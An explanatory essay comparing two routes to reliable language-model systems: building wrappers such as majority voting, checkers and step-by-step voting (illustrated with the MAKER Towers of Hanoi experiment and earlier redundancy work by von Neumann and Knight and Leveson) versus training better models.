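# Making AI Systems Reliable by Voting and Checking or by Improving the Model

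## Single answers, wrappers and what reliability means

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. What it writes depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Companies now use these models for work where mistakes matter, such as writing software, answering customers or auditing accounts. The models get some of this work wrong, and developers can reduce the errors in two broad ways. They can train a better model, or they can leave the weights unchanged and build a procedure around the model, such as asking the same question several times and taking a vote. Engineers studied the second approach on unreliable hardware as early as the 1950s, and their calculations still describe when it reduces errors and when it increases them.

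### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, the model makes a forward pass, in which it takes in the text so far as numbers, combines them with its weights through layers of arithmetic, and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling routine picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This repeats for each token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes. One complete answer drawn this way is a sample. A second sample for the same question may differ, since one different pick near the start can change everything after it.

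A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of token. At temperature zero the routine always takes the most probable token, but the output can still vary between runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran AI agents (models that carry out tasks by calling tools over many steps) five times per task, at temperature zero wherever the model allowed it, and the runs still differed. One cause is that rounding makes a sum depend slightly on the order in which the computer adds the numbers, and that order can depend on how busy the server is. The variation is large enough to affect published scores. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a set of software repair tasks and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points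 depending on which run they picked.

### Changing the weights or leaving them alone

Developers can improve a model's weights through several kinds of training. Pretraining adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text, and a developer can do more of it, with a larger model or better data. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the choices behind the high-scoring attempts more likely. After any of these, the user still asks once and gets one answer.

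A wrapper, which many engineers call scaffolding, is any procedure around the model that changes the system's output without changing the weights. A majority vote draws several answers and returns the most frequent one. When all the answers come from one model, the method is called self-consistency. A checker accepts, rejects or scores an answer. It may be a validator, which applies fixed rules such as a unit test or a proof checker, or a verifier, which is a trained model. Best-of-n draws n answers and returns the one a checker scores highest. In debate, several models, or several copies of one, read each other's answers and revise their own before the system chooses a final answer. Abstention means returning no answer, or passing the case to a person, when the votes or checks fall short of a threshold. Working systems often combine several of these methods.

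### Average accuracy and reliability

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, take their definition of reliability from older engineering practice. A reliable system performs its intended function dependably, over a stated period and under stated conditions, and there is evidence that it does. They treat average benchmark accuracy as a measure of capability that does not show whether a system is reliable in this sense. They also count a system as behaving reliably when it detects a gap in its own reasoning and refers the case to a person. A wrapper can therefore add reliability by this standard even if it answers fewer questions.

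The measure pass@1 is the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a model solves a task on 90% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%, while its pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A firm that runs this task once every weekday will get through a week without a failure only about six weeks in ten. A high pass@k is useful only if something can pick out a successful attempt, and if a checker lets wrong answers through, the success rate will be lower than pass@k.

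An average score over many tasks doesn't show how a model's errors are distributed. Two models could both score 90% but fail in different ways. One might solve every task on nine attempts in ten, so that its errors are spread across all the tasks, while the other solves 90% of the tasks every time and always fails the rest.

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | Majority vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
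| Errors scattered over all tasks | 90% | 99.999% | 59% | 99.1% |
| Errors fixed on one task in ten | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Voting removes nearly all the scattered errors and none of the fixed ones. Real models make both kinds. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of auditing tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 69% of single attempts. It passed 44% of the tasks on all eight attempts, failed 13% every time, and had mixed results on the other 43%. If every task had the same 69% chance of success, it would have passed only about 5% of them on all eight attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 had almost equal averages on the benchmark, 28% and 29%, but Gemini passed 18% of the tasks on all eight attempts and Kimi passed almost none.

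Rankings can change with the measure too. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) covers 507 business tasks, with twenty attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts but second on succeeding all twenty times. Kimi K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% every time. All these figures describe attempts already made. *Bank-World* (2026) points out that using pass^k to forecast new attempts requires assuming that attempts at a given task are independent and have the same chance of success.

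Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that accuracy had risen much faster than their reliability score, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This is some evidence that better models don't automatically become more consistent, though it is weaker than it may seem. The score deliberately excludes accuracy, so a model that failed every task every time would get full marks for consistency of outcome. A new model could therefore make far fewer errors and gain little on this scale.

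The gap between pass@1 and pass@k is also a reason to train a model further. If the model solves a task on some attempts, reinforcement learning can make it do so more often. But according to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), pass@k neither predicts nor limits what the model will achieve after training.

### Errors over many steps

Small error rates add up when a task has many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, every step is necessary, and it can't repair mistakes, it will finish a 100-step task correctly with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To finish 99% of such tasks, it would need to get 99.99% of steps right, a hundredfold cut in its error rate. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) says agents are hard to evaluate partly because they work over many steps, calling tools and adapting to intermediate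 results. The 37% figure is too low for an agent that can notice and correct its own mistakes.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose three voters answer a yes-or-no question, and each is independently wrong 10% of the time. The probability that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the probability that all three are wrong is 0.1%. The majority is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time, which is almost three quarters less often than a single voter. In general, if each voter independently errs with probability q, the majority of three errs with probability 3q² − 2q³, which is an improvement only when q is below one half. If three voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time, and adding more voters of the same quality makes the result worse.

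The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it with two conditions, independence and competence. Independence means that whether one voter is right carries no information about whether another is. Competence means that every voter has the same probability of being right, and that it is greater than one half. If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

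The threshold of one half applies to questions with two possible answers. When there are more, the right answer can win with less than half of the samples. If a model is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over six wrong answers, the right answer will almost certainly be the most frequent in a large enough vote. But if the model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, a large enough vote will almost certainly return that answer.

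Independence is the harder condition to meet. Voters who never communicate still share evidence, concepts and methods, and these common causes make them right or wrong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one can recover independence by holding the common causes fixed and considering only what varies between voters. Competence then becomes the problem, because most voters are wrong in the circumstances where the evidence is misleading.

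Samples from a single language model fit this description closely, since they are independent random draws once the question and weights are fixed. On some questions, though, the model is more likely than not to give one particular wrong answer, and taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win the vote. How much voting between different models helps depends on whether they tend to fail on the same questions.

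### Redundant machines

John von Neumann worked through the same problem for computing hardware in lectures at the California Institute of Technology. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952), three identical machines receive the same input, and a component called a majority organ outputs the result that most of them give. If each machine's output is wrong with probability q and the organ malfunctions with probability ε, the voted output is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3q² − 2q³). Repeating the process keeps errors under control only if ε is below one sixth. Above that, every further stage moves the probability of error closer to one half. Von Neumann's full construction, which protects a whole network, needed components that fail less than 0.73% of the time. It also roughly tripled the number of components for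 each added layer of depth, and von Neumann called it impractical.

A simpler version, called triple modular redundancy, became a standard technique. Designers build three copies of each module and take a majority vote on their outputs. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, showed that the benefit depends heavily on the size of the module. If a computer has a 37% chance of completing its mission without a failure, tripling the whole computer would lower that chance, but splitting it into 60 modules and tripling each, with perfect voting circuits, would raise it to 95%. The same is true of the 100-step task. If an agent runs the whole task three times and at least two runs must succeed, the chance of success is 30%, below the 37% for a single run. If it votes among three attempts at every step, the chance rises to 97%, as long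 as the attempts are independent and the voting never goes wrong.

Voting circuits sometimes fail, and Lyons and Vanderkulk found that dividing a system into smaller voted modules lowers reliability beyond a certain point. They presented redundancy, the wrapper in this case, as a supplement to good components and simple design, not a replacement for them, because it helps most when the parts are already reliable.

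The same limits appear when the modules are language models. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read chemical hazard codes from images of official web pages and took a majority vote on each code. On substances with two or more codes, the models failed on 0 of 70, 7 of 69 and 30 of 70 runs, and the vote failed on 1 of 70. Voting protected the system from the weakest model but gave no clear gain over using the best model alone. The test covered only nine substances, each repeated ten times, so the comparison with the best model is imprecise. They also calculate that a voting step failing on 5% of cases would largely erase the advantage over the middle model, and adding agents cannot bring the system's failure rate below that of the voting step.

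### Programs written apart that fail together

Copies of one program all have the same bugs. N-version programming, which dates from 1978, tries to avoid this by having several teams write the program separately from the same specification. The versions then run in parallel, and a voter takes the majority output. The method's promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

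Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work, and each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program. The individual programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed at once on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

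The common faults in the preliminary analysis all appeared at both universities, so a shared classroom does not explain them. They came from the difficulty of the problem itself. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

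Knight and Leveson drew a narrow conclusion from one small program. They wrote that N-version programming might still work, but that its reliability could be lower than the independence assumption predicts, and that a system might need more versions to reach its reliability target. Some proponents of the method attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done.

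Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Grouping the programs in threes and taking a majority vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. When two programs in a trio made the same mistake, the voted answer was also wrong.

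## The case for building reliability around the model

Memory chips flip bits and communication lines lose them, but computers and networks still work dependably because designers build in redundancy that lets a system find and repair most of these errors. Supporters of wrappers believe developers can make language models dependable in the same way, by accepting that the model will sometimes be wrong and correcting its errors before they build up. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this on a puzzle with more than a million moves. Their system used a small model that gets roughly one move in a thousand wrong, and it finished the puzzle without a mistake.

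### Correcting errors before they build up

If nothing corrects the errors in a long chain of operations, the output gradually loses any connection with the input. Von Neumann illustrated this with a memory cell that stores one bit by sending a pulse round a loop. If the cell has probability ε of an error on each cycle, the chance that the bit is correct after s cycles is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ. When ε is 0.1%, that chance falls to 57% after 1,000 cycles, slightly better than guessing.

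Besides tripling the machinery, von Neumann proposed multiplexing, which sends each signal along a bundle of many lines. The bundle counts as "on" when nearly all its lines are on. Each operation adds errors, so a restoring stage then shuffles copies of the lines and takes the majority of each group of three. This reduces the share of wrong lines, as a vote of three would, provided the errors fall on the lines at random. Because no single line determines the result, the system can be more reliable than its last component.

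Aksu (2026), in *Maestro Order*, applies this reasoning to language models and adds some practical points. Checking an answer often takes less computation than producing one, and a wrapper can use more calls on hard cases than on easy ones. A wrapper also works with any model, so it can stay in place when a better one comes out. Its settings may need to change, though, because the right number of votes depends on how often the particular model errs. Aksu's results come from a simulation with made-up solvers and checkers, in which a solver that is right 55% of the time reaches 98% after two checks and 99.9% after four. This confirms the arithmetic, but real checkers may be worse than the simulated ones.

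Supporters also say that wrappers are easier to inspect than models, because a wrapper can record each step and vote, while nobody can read a model's weights and see why it made a particular mistake. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), from the company lab where most of Meyerson's team works, treats reliability as a system design problem and lists transparency among the benefits of this approach. Meyerson and colleagues add that it is safer to give each model call only a small piece of the work, because developers can restrict and audit the calls more easily and separate calls have less opportunity to collude.

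### How MAKER works

Meyerson's team tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. Apple researchers had earlier asked leading reasoning models to write out the full list of moves. The models did well with up to five or six disks but, according to Cognizant, failed completely beyond about eight.

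MAKER makes a separate call to a model for each move instead of requesting the full list at once. Each prompt contains only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns its next move and the resulting position, and a program copies these into the next prompt. The prompt therefore stays about the same length throughout. A single model writing out thousands of moves has to work with an ever longer text, and models become less reliable as their text grows.

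Splitting the task this way creates a million places where it can fail, but Meyerson and colleagues argue that one long call also has many chances to go wrong, and that splitting lets the system correct each move before the next one depends on it. MAKER votes on every move, whereas developers who use voting for programming tasks usually compare whole programs.

Under the "first to lead by k" voting rule, the system keeps drawing samples for the current move until one answer has k more votes than any other. If k is 3, voting ends after the first three samples if they all agree and continues otherwise. Two samples count as the same answer only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly.

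Before counting a vote, MAKER discards any response that is too long or breaks the required format and draws a new one, a step Meyerson's team calls red-flagging. In early trials, the team noticed that formatting errors often came with errors in reasoning, and that a model whose reasoning had gone wrong tended to repeat itself. Many developers instead write software to repair badly formatted answers. Because each call covers just one move, discarding a response wastes little work.

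### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each sample is right with probability p, and that all the wrong samples give the same wrong answer. This is the worst case for the vote, since the wrong votes all count together. The right answer wins when it is k votes ahead, for example after a + k right votes and a wrong ones. If every right vote in that sequence became wrong and every wrong vote became right, the wrong answer would win instead. The original sequence is more likely than this mirror image by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ, because it has k more right votes than wrong ones. The factor is the same for every such pair of sequences, so it also gives the overall odds that the right answer wins. The probability is therefore

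1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p at 90% and k at 3, the odds that the vote is right are 9³ to 1, or 729 to 1, so it is wrong about 0.14% of the time. It takes 3.7 samples on average. A fixed majority vote of five uses more samples and is wrong 0.86% of the time. The sequential vote does better because it stops early when the samples agree and takes more samples on the moves where they disagree.

For a task with s steps, every vote must come out right. If the steps are equally hard and their errors are independent, the chance of completing the whole task is

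(1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ))ˢ.

To finish with probability t, the required lead is the smallest whole number above roughly

ln(s / ln(1/t)) / ln(p/(1 − p)).

The number of steps appears only inside a logarithm, so k grows very slowly. Each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p). At 99.9% accuracy this factor is 999, so one extra vote is enough for a task almost a thousand times longer. The table applies the formula to a million steps with a 95% target.

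| Accuracy per step | Lead required (k) | Chance of finishing all million steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 99.9% | 3.0 |
| 99% | 4 | 99.0% | 4.1 |
| 90% | 8 | 97.7% | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 96.1% | 210 |

Without voting, a model with 99.9% accuracy would make its first mistake after about a thousand steps on average, and would have almost no chance of finishing. A lead of two votes would raise its chance to 37%, and a lead of three to 99.9%. The last row shows how quickly the number of votes needed grows as accuracy falls towards one half. If there is a single competing wrong answer, no lead is large enough when accuracy is one half or lower.

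For a task of s steps, the total number of calls grows in proportion to s times ln s, slightly faster than the number of steps. The samples for each step can run in parallel, so running time grows only in proportion to the number of steps. This scaling depends on giving each call a single step. If one call had to produce 100 steps at 99% accuracy each, only 37% of samples would match either the right sequence or its leading rival. With 1,000 steps per call, about one sample in 23,000 would match, and the system would spend nearly all its money on answers that match no others.

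### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues first measured how often different models got a single move wrong, which was easy because the correct moves are known in advance. Small models without extended reasoning did about as well as some more advanced ones, and error rates barely changed as the number of disks increased. They chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which had the lowest projected cost among the proprietary models, and calculated that k should be 3. The open-weight gpt-oss-20B had an even lower projected cost, but its hosting service was less dependable.

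They also checked whether the errors repeated. In two runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model got no move wrong both times. This result is encouraging but limited evidence. At an error rate near one in a thousand, each run would contain about ten errors, so the test could easily miss a handful of especially difficult moves among a million.

For the full run, MAKER discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or had a formatting error. It drew the first sample at temperature zero and the others at 0.1. It completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. A simpler rule, in which the first answer to reach three votes wins, would also have solved the whole puzzle.

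One move, number 10,241, took 18 rounds. The model had to move disk 2 onto disk 13. In some samples it misread the list of disks on another peg, taking the bottom disk for the top one, and moved disk 13 instead. These samples made the same wrong move but wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so MAKER counted them as two answers, which split the votes for the wrong move. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing when Meyerson's team drew more samples afterwards. The wrong move put disk 13 on top of disk 2, which is illegal, so a simple rule check would have caught it.

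Discarding suspect answers helped in an unexpected way, by reducing the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, far more often than short ones, but they were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average accuracy and didn't reduce the lead the vote needed. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves in the whole run. There were many more such moves when Meyerson's team allowed long responses and repaired bad formatting. Discarding the suspect responses removed a large part of this excess.

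The formula uses an average error rate, but the outcome can depend on the worst step. Suppose a single move among the million had an accuracy of 60%, with all its errors going to one wrong answer. Voting until one answer led by three would settle that move correctly 77% of the time, so the whole task could succeed at most 77% of the time, however easy the other moves were. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They found a few moves with much higher error rates than the rest, for no apparent reason, and suggest rewording the prompt between samples or mixing different models, though they needed neither method for this puzzle.

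### What the puzzle leaves out

A short conventional program can solve the Towers of Hanoi perfectly with very little computation. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they chose the puzzle because they could increase the number of steps at will and check every one, not because they needed a solution. Because the puzzle allows no mistakes, the system also has to deal with rare errors that a more forgiving test would miss. Those are good reasons for using the puzzle as a test. The result shows that step-by-step voting can keep a chain of model calls accurate over a very large number of steps, but it is not an example of a useful task that only such a chain can do.

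The prompt also contained the strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it was to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk alone. The model only had to apply this rule to the current position and never had to plan. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they did this to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one. They add that models asked for a strategy usually suggest this one. The reply is reasonable, but it means the result applies only to work for which someone already has a reliable procedure.

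The hardest objection is that many tasks have no known division into small steps. MAKER needs each step to be easy enough that the right answer is likely to come up and no wrong answer comes up more often. It also needs answers that a program can compare. A move in a puzzle meets both conditions, but a paragraph of a legal argument may have many good versions, no two alike. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to decide when two answers mean the same thing, which would add another component that can fail. They say the central open question for their approach is whether there are important tasks that nobody can divide.

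They made a first attempt at having agents break a problem into steps automatically, using multiplication of large numbers, which language models find difficult. Some agents split a problem into two simpler ones and proposed how to combine the results. Others voted on the proposed splits and the combined answers. With more votes, the system, again built on gpt-4.1-mini, solved every five-digit multiplication in the trial and 95% of six-digit ones, well above a single agent. This goes further than the Hanoi experiment because the agents found the steps themselves. But multiplication has a standard method that models have seen many times, and ordinary software does it perfectly.

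The comparison with error-correcting codes weakens here too. The designer of a code adds extra bits so that the receiver can detect errors. In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) extend the mathematics of such codes to groups of agents that check one another's work, but they note that the agents have to use whatever checks the task provides. In their example, a four-step proof has an arithmetic slip in the third step. If a check passes, every step it covers is sound, but a failed check shows only that at least one of them is wrong. It identifies the bad step only if the others are already known to be right. Some groups of steps can therefore remain unresolved however many rounds of checking the system runs. The theory also assumes that an agent may give no answer but never gives a wrong one. It doesn't cover confident mistakes or shared failures,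 the two hardest problems for a vote among language models.

### Attempts on less orderly tasks

Several projects in 2026 tried similar methods on office work. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) splits business tasks so that each unit can be checked separately and produces outputs similar enough for several agents to vote on.

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the company Isotopes AI that uses vetoes instead of votes. It has more than 50 specialised agents. A planner writes a plan with criteria for success, a person approves it, other agents do the work, and critics can reject the result and send it back. The critics run on models from different companies than the agents they check, in the hope that they will have different blind spots.

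In one case the system had to match nine invoices from three vendors against a company's accounts. It divided the job into eight steps. A critic detected missing invoice numbers, dates and amounts, and the agents needed four attempts to read one vendor's invoices and two for each of the others. The system matched eight invoices and correctly marked the ninth as awaiting payment. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report that across 522 sessions with real users the system caught over 90% of errors before users saw them, with an overhead of 38.6%. These sessions are much closer to ordinary work than the Towers of Hanoi, but the evidence is weaker. The developers were evaluating their own product, and real sessions, unlike the puzzle, have no list of correct answers, so the count would omit errors that both the critics and the users missed.

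Other work shows agents failing to divide tasks into steps correctly. In *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of long, repetitive computer tasks, several agents could not reliably turn an instruction such as "file an expense report" into the steps of opening a receipt, reading the amount and entering it in a form. Most of these agents ran on small or older models, and stronger ones did better. *Multi-Modal Agents for Power Distribution Defect Detection* (2026) describes an agent that planned inspections of power equipment. It needlessly split single areas into several parts and created tasks for equipment that didn't exist. Voting on each step would not help here, since agents could agree on how to inspect equipment that doesn't exist. A better model might help, because the agent lacked knowledge of the field.

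Dividing a task more finely also has drawbacks. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes the trade-off with a simple mathematical model. A single agent carries a growing record of everything it has done, and its error rate depends on how much text it has to attend to. If several agents share the task, each has less to read because it starts with a short summary from the one before, but writing that summary uses up part of the previous agent's thinking budget. In the Towers of Hanoi, this handoff takes little of the budget and loses nothing, because the next call needs only the positions of the 20 disks and the last move. A summary of a week's work on a large program would be longer and would probably leave things out. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey that covers robots as well as software agents, likewise finds that no single level of division suits every task,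 because steps that are too large overwhelm the component that carries them out and steps that are too small require more coordination.

### Whether errors really compound

The argument for correcting every step assumes that small errors add up until a long task almost always fails. This is true of the Towers of Hanoi because one wrong move counts as failure. Researchers disagree about how far it is true of other tasks.

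The computer scientist Yann LeCun made a well-known version of the argument about text. If each token is wrong with probability e, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, respond that mistakes in most tokens do little damage. They cite work that found only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. These key tokens include factual claims and logical connections. The others mostly follow from grammar and from what the text has already established.

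Arbuzov's team therefore uses two error rates. If j of the n tokens are key tokens, the chance of a correct answer is about

(1 − e_key)ʲ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where e_non, the error rate for the other tokens, is close to zero. Take an answer of 1,000 tokens. If every token has a 1% chance of a fatal error, the answer will be right about 0.004% of the time. If only 90 tokens carry that risk, it will be right 40% of the time.

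This explains why models can write long, coherent passages, but by itself it only slows the exponential decline. If key tokens always make up 9% of the text, an answer of 10,000 tokens has 900 of them, and its chance of being right falls to about 0.01%. The decline stops being exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. They suggest that even a book-length argument may depend on a limited number of crucial decisions. They call their account a synthesis, not a derivation, and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all its quantities together on one benchmark.

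A similar dispute concerns agents. The evaluation group METR measures how an agent's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord found that a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work fitted METR's data well. An agent would then have a half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. Ord changed his mind in 2026, after analyses suggested that the risk falls as a task goes on.

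Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that these success curves cannot settle the question. Suppose an agent has a constant 50% risk of failure per hour on half of all tasks and a constant 5% risk on the other half. In the first hour it fails on 27.5% of tasks. Most of the tasks still running after that are the easy ones, so the failure rate in the second hour is only about 20%. The risk seems to fall with time even though it is constant on every task. Zhao proves that a curve of the usual shape can arise even if the risk rises during each task. Repeated attempts at the same tasks can help separate these explanations, but only if the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one.

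Zhao tested that condition in four experiments with two open-weight reasoning models. Each model carried out a sequence of steps that a program could check, and Zhao compared its accuracy on the same opening steps in short and long versions of the task. Accuracy was lower in the longer version every time. For both models, the largest part of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. Besides voting, MAKER's design gives a model only the information it needs for the next step, and these results suggest that this may make the step more accurate. The task was artificial, though, and the experiments covered only two model families.

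Agents can also make mistakes and still succeed. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) examined agents that search for information and write up an answer, and found errors in 36.9% of the successful runs. Missed checks and searches among the wrong set of candidates were relatively rare, but runs that contained them were more likely to fail. Agents looked things up often and fairly safely, but made many more errors per step when making decisions or finishing their answers. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) proposes that long tasks fail even faster than a constant risk would predict because agents rarely notice and undo early errors. A failure to recover would explain why errors are often fatal, but for the risk to grow during a task, early errors would also have to make later ones more likely.

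If a few decisions determine most outcomes, a wrapper could save money by voting only on those, and Arbuzov and colleagues recommend concentrating computation there. But the wrapper would need a way to find them. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), people labelled every step of 2,620 agent runs in software, computer use and science, and marked where each failed run first went wrong. Every automatic judge in the study was biased even on the easier question of whether a run had failed. Some flagged too many correct runs as failures, and others missed real failures.

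## The case for improving the model itself

A vote or a checker can return a right answer only if the model produces one. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 13% of the tasks in *FinancialAuditBench* on all eight attempts, so even a perfect checker choosing among those attempts could not have scored above 87%. Developers who prefer to improve the model see this as the basic weakness of voting and checking. If a model lacks a fact or misunderstands a kind of task, more samples will mostly repeat the failure. Training can remove the failure, and the model still has to generate only one answer per task.

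The limit is strict only for wrappers that choose among complete answers. Other wrappers can give the model information it lacks, for example by connecting it to a search engine, or divide a task into parts the model can manage. MAKER divided its task this way, but it still needed a model that could handle each individual move.

### The bitter lesson

The historical argument for better models comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton that predates today's wrappers. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, "and by a large margin". The cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, but researchers tend to design for the computing power they have and make up for its limits by building in their own knowledge of the subject. In slightly more time than a typical project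 takes, far more computation becomes available and general methods overtake these designs. In chess, many researchers tried to program in the understanding of strong players, but Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied mainly on massive search.

Many wrappers contain this kind of built-in knowledge. When engineers assign one agent to plan and another to critique, or write out the eight steps for matching an invoice, they encode their own idea of how to do the work. The structure makes up for something the current model does badly. A later model may do it well without help. The extra calls then still cost money, and the structure may hold the model to a worse method than it would otherwise use.

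Sutton's argument doesn't count against every wrapper. Michael Nielsen, in notes on the essay, describes the winning methods as "notably search and learning". Drawing many samples and keeping the best is a simple form of search. It needs no knowledge of the subject, and it improves with more computation as long as the checker is good enough. Majority voting and best-of-n therefore count as general methods, while hand-written roles and steps are the kind of structure Sutton expects general methods to beat. His argument is also about the long run. A company with invoices to process this year can't wait two years for a better model, but it can use a wrapper now and discard it when that model arrives.

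### Small gains and long tasks

Supporters of wrappers use compounding errors as a reason to correct every step. The same arithmetic is also a reason to improve the model. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, assume independent errors that the model can't repair, so its chance of completing H steps at accuracy p is pᴴ. Setting this equal to a target success rate s and taking logarithms gives the longest task the model can complete at that rate:

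H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When accuracy is high, the achievable task length is almost exactly inversely proportional to the error rate, so halving the errors doubles the length. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy adds less than one point to a single-step benchmark but makes the achievable task ten times longer. Suppose a model begins with 50% accuracy and a task length of one step. To double the length six times, its accuracy must rise to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and then 99%. Each gain is smaller than the one before, so progress would appear to slow on a benchmark of short questions. Sinha and colleagues argue that this is how the task lengths measured by METR could double every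 seven months while gains on short tests shrank.

An agent that succeeds half the time is of little use for most unattended work. The table's last column shows how much shorter tasks have to be when failure must be rare.

By this arithmetic, anything that lowers the error rate per step, including voting, lets a model complete longer tasks. If errors were independent, a majority vote of three would raise accuracy from 99% to 99.97%, and the task length at which the model succeeds half the time would rise from 69 steps to about 2,300, for three times the computation. Supporters of improving the model therefore also need to argue that voting helps less than this in practice. Sinha's team also tested that claim, using a task simple enough to isolate the errors.

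### Carrying out a plan

The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The prompt supplies all the knowledge and the whole plan, so the task tests only whether the model can keep carrying out the plan. Sinha and colleagues tested two families of open-weight models, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion weights) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion). They told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

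All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, the largest Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, that would not have happened until turn 69. The result implies an average accuracy per turn of about 95% or lower.

Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones, although the task needed no knowledge the smaller ones lacked. Sinha's team tested too few model sizes to fit a formula but saw no sign that the gains were shrinking. This is good evidence that a better model is more reliable even at work a weaker one already knows how to do. One explanation they mention is that larger models may contain several internal circuits for the same operation, which together reduce errors. If so, these models have a form of redundancy inside their weights.

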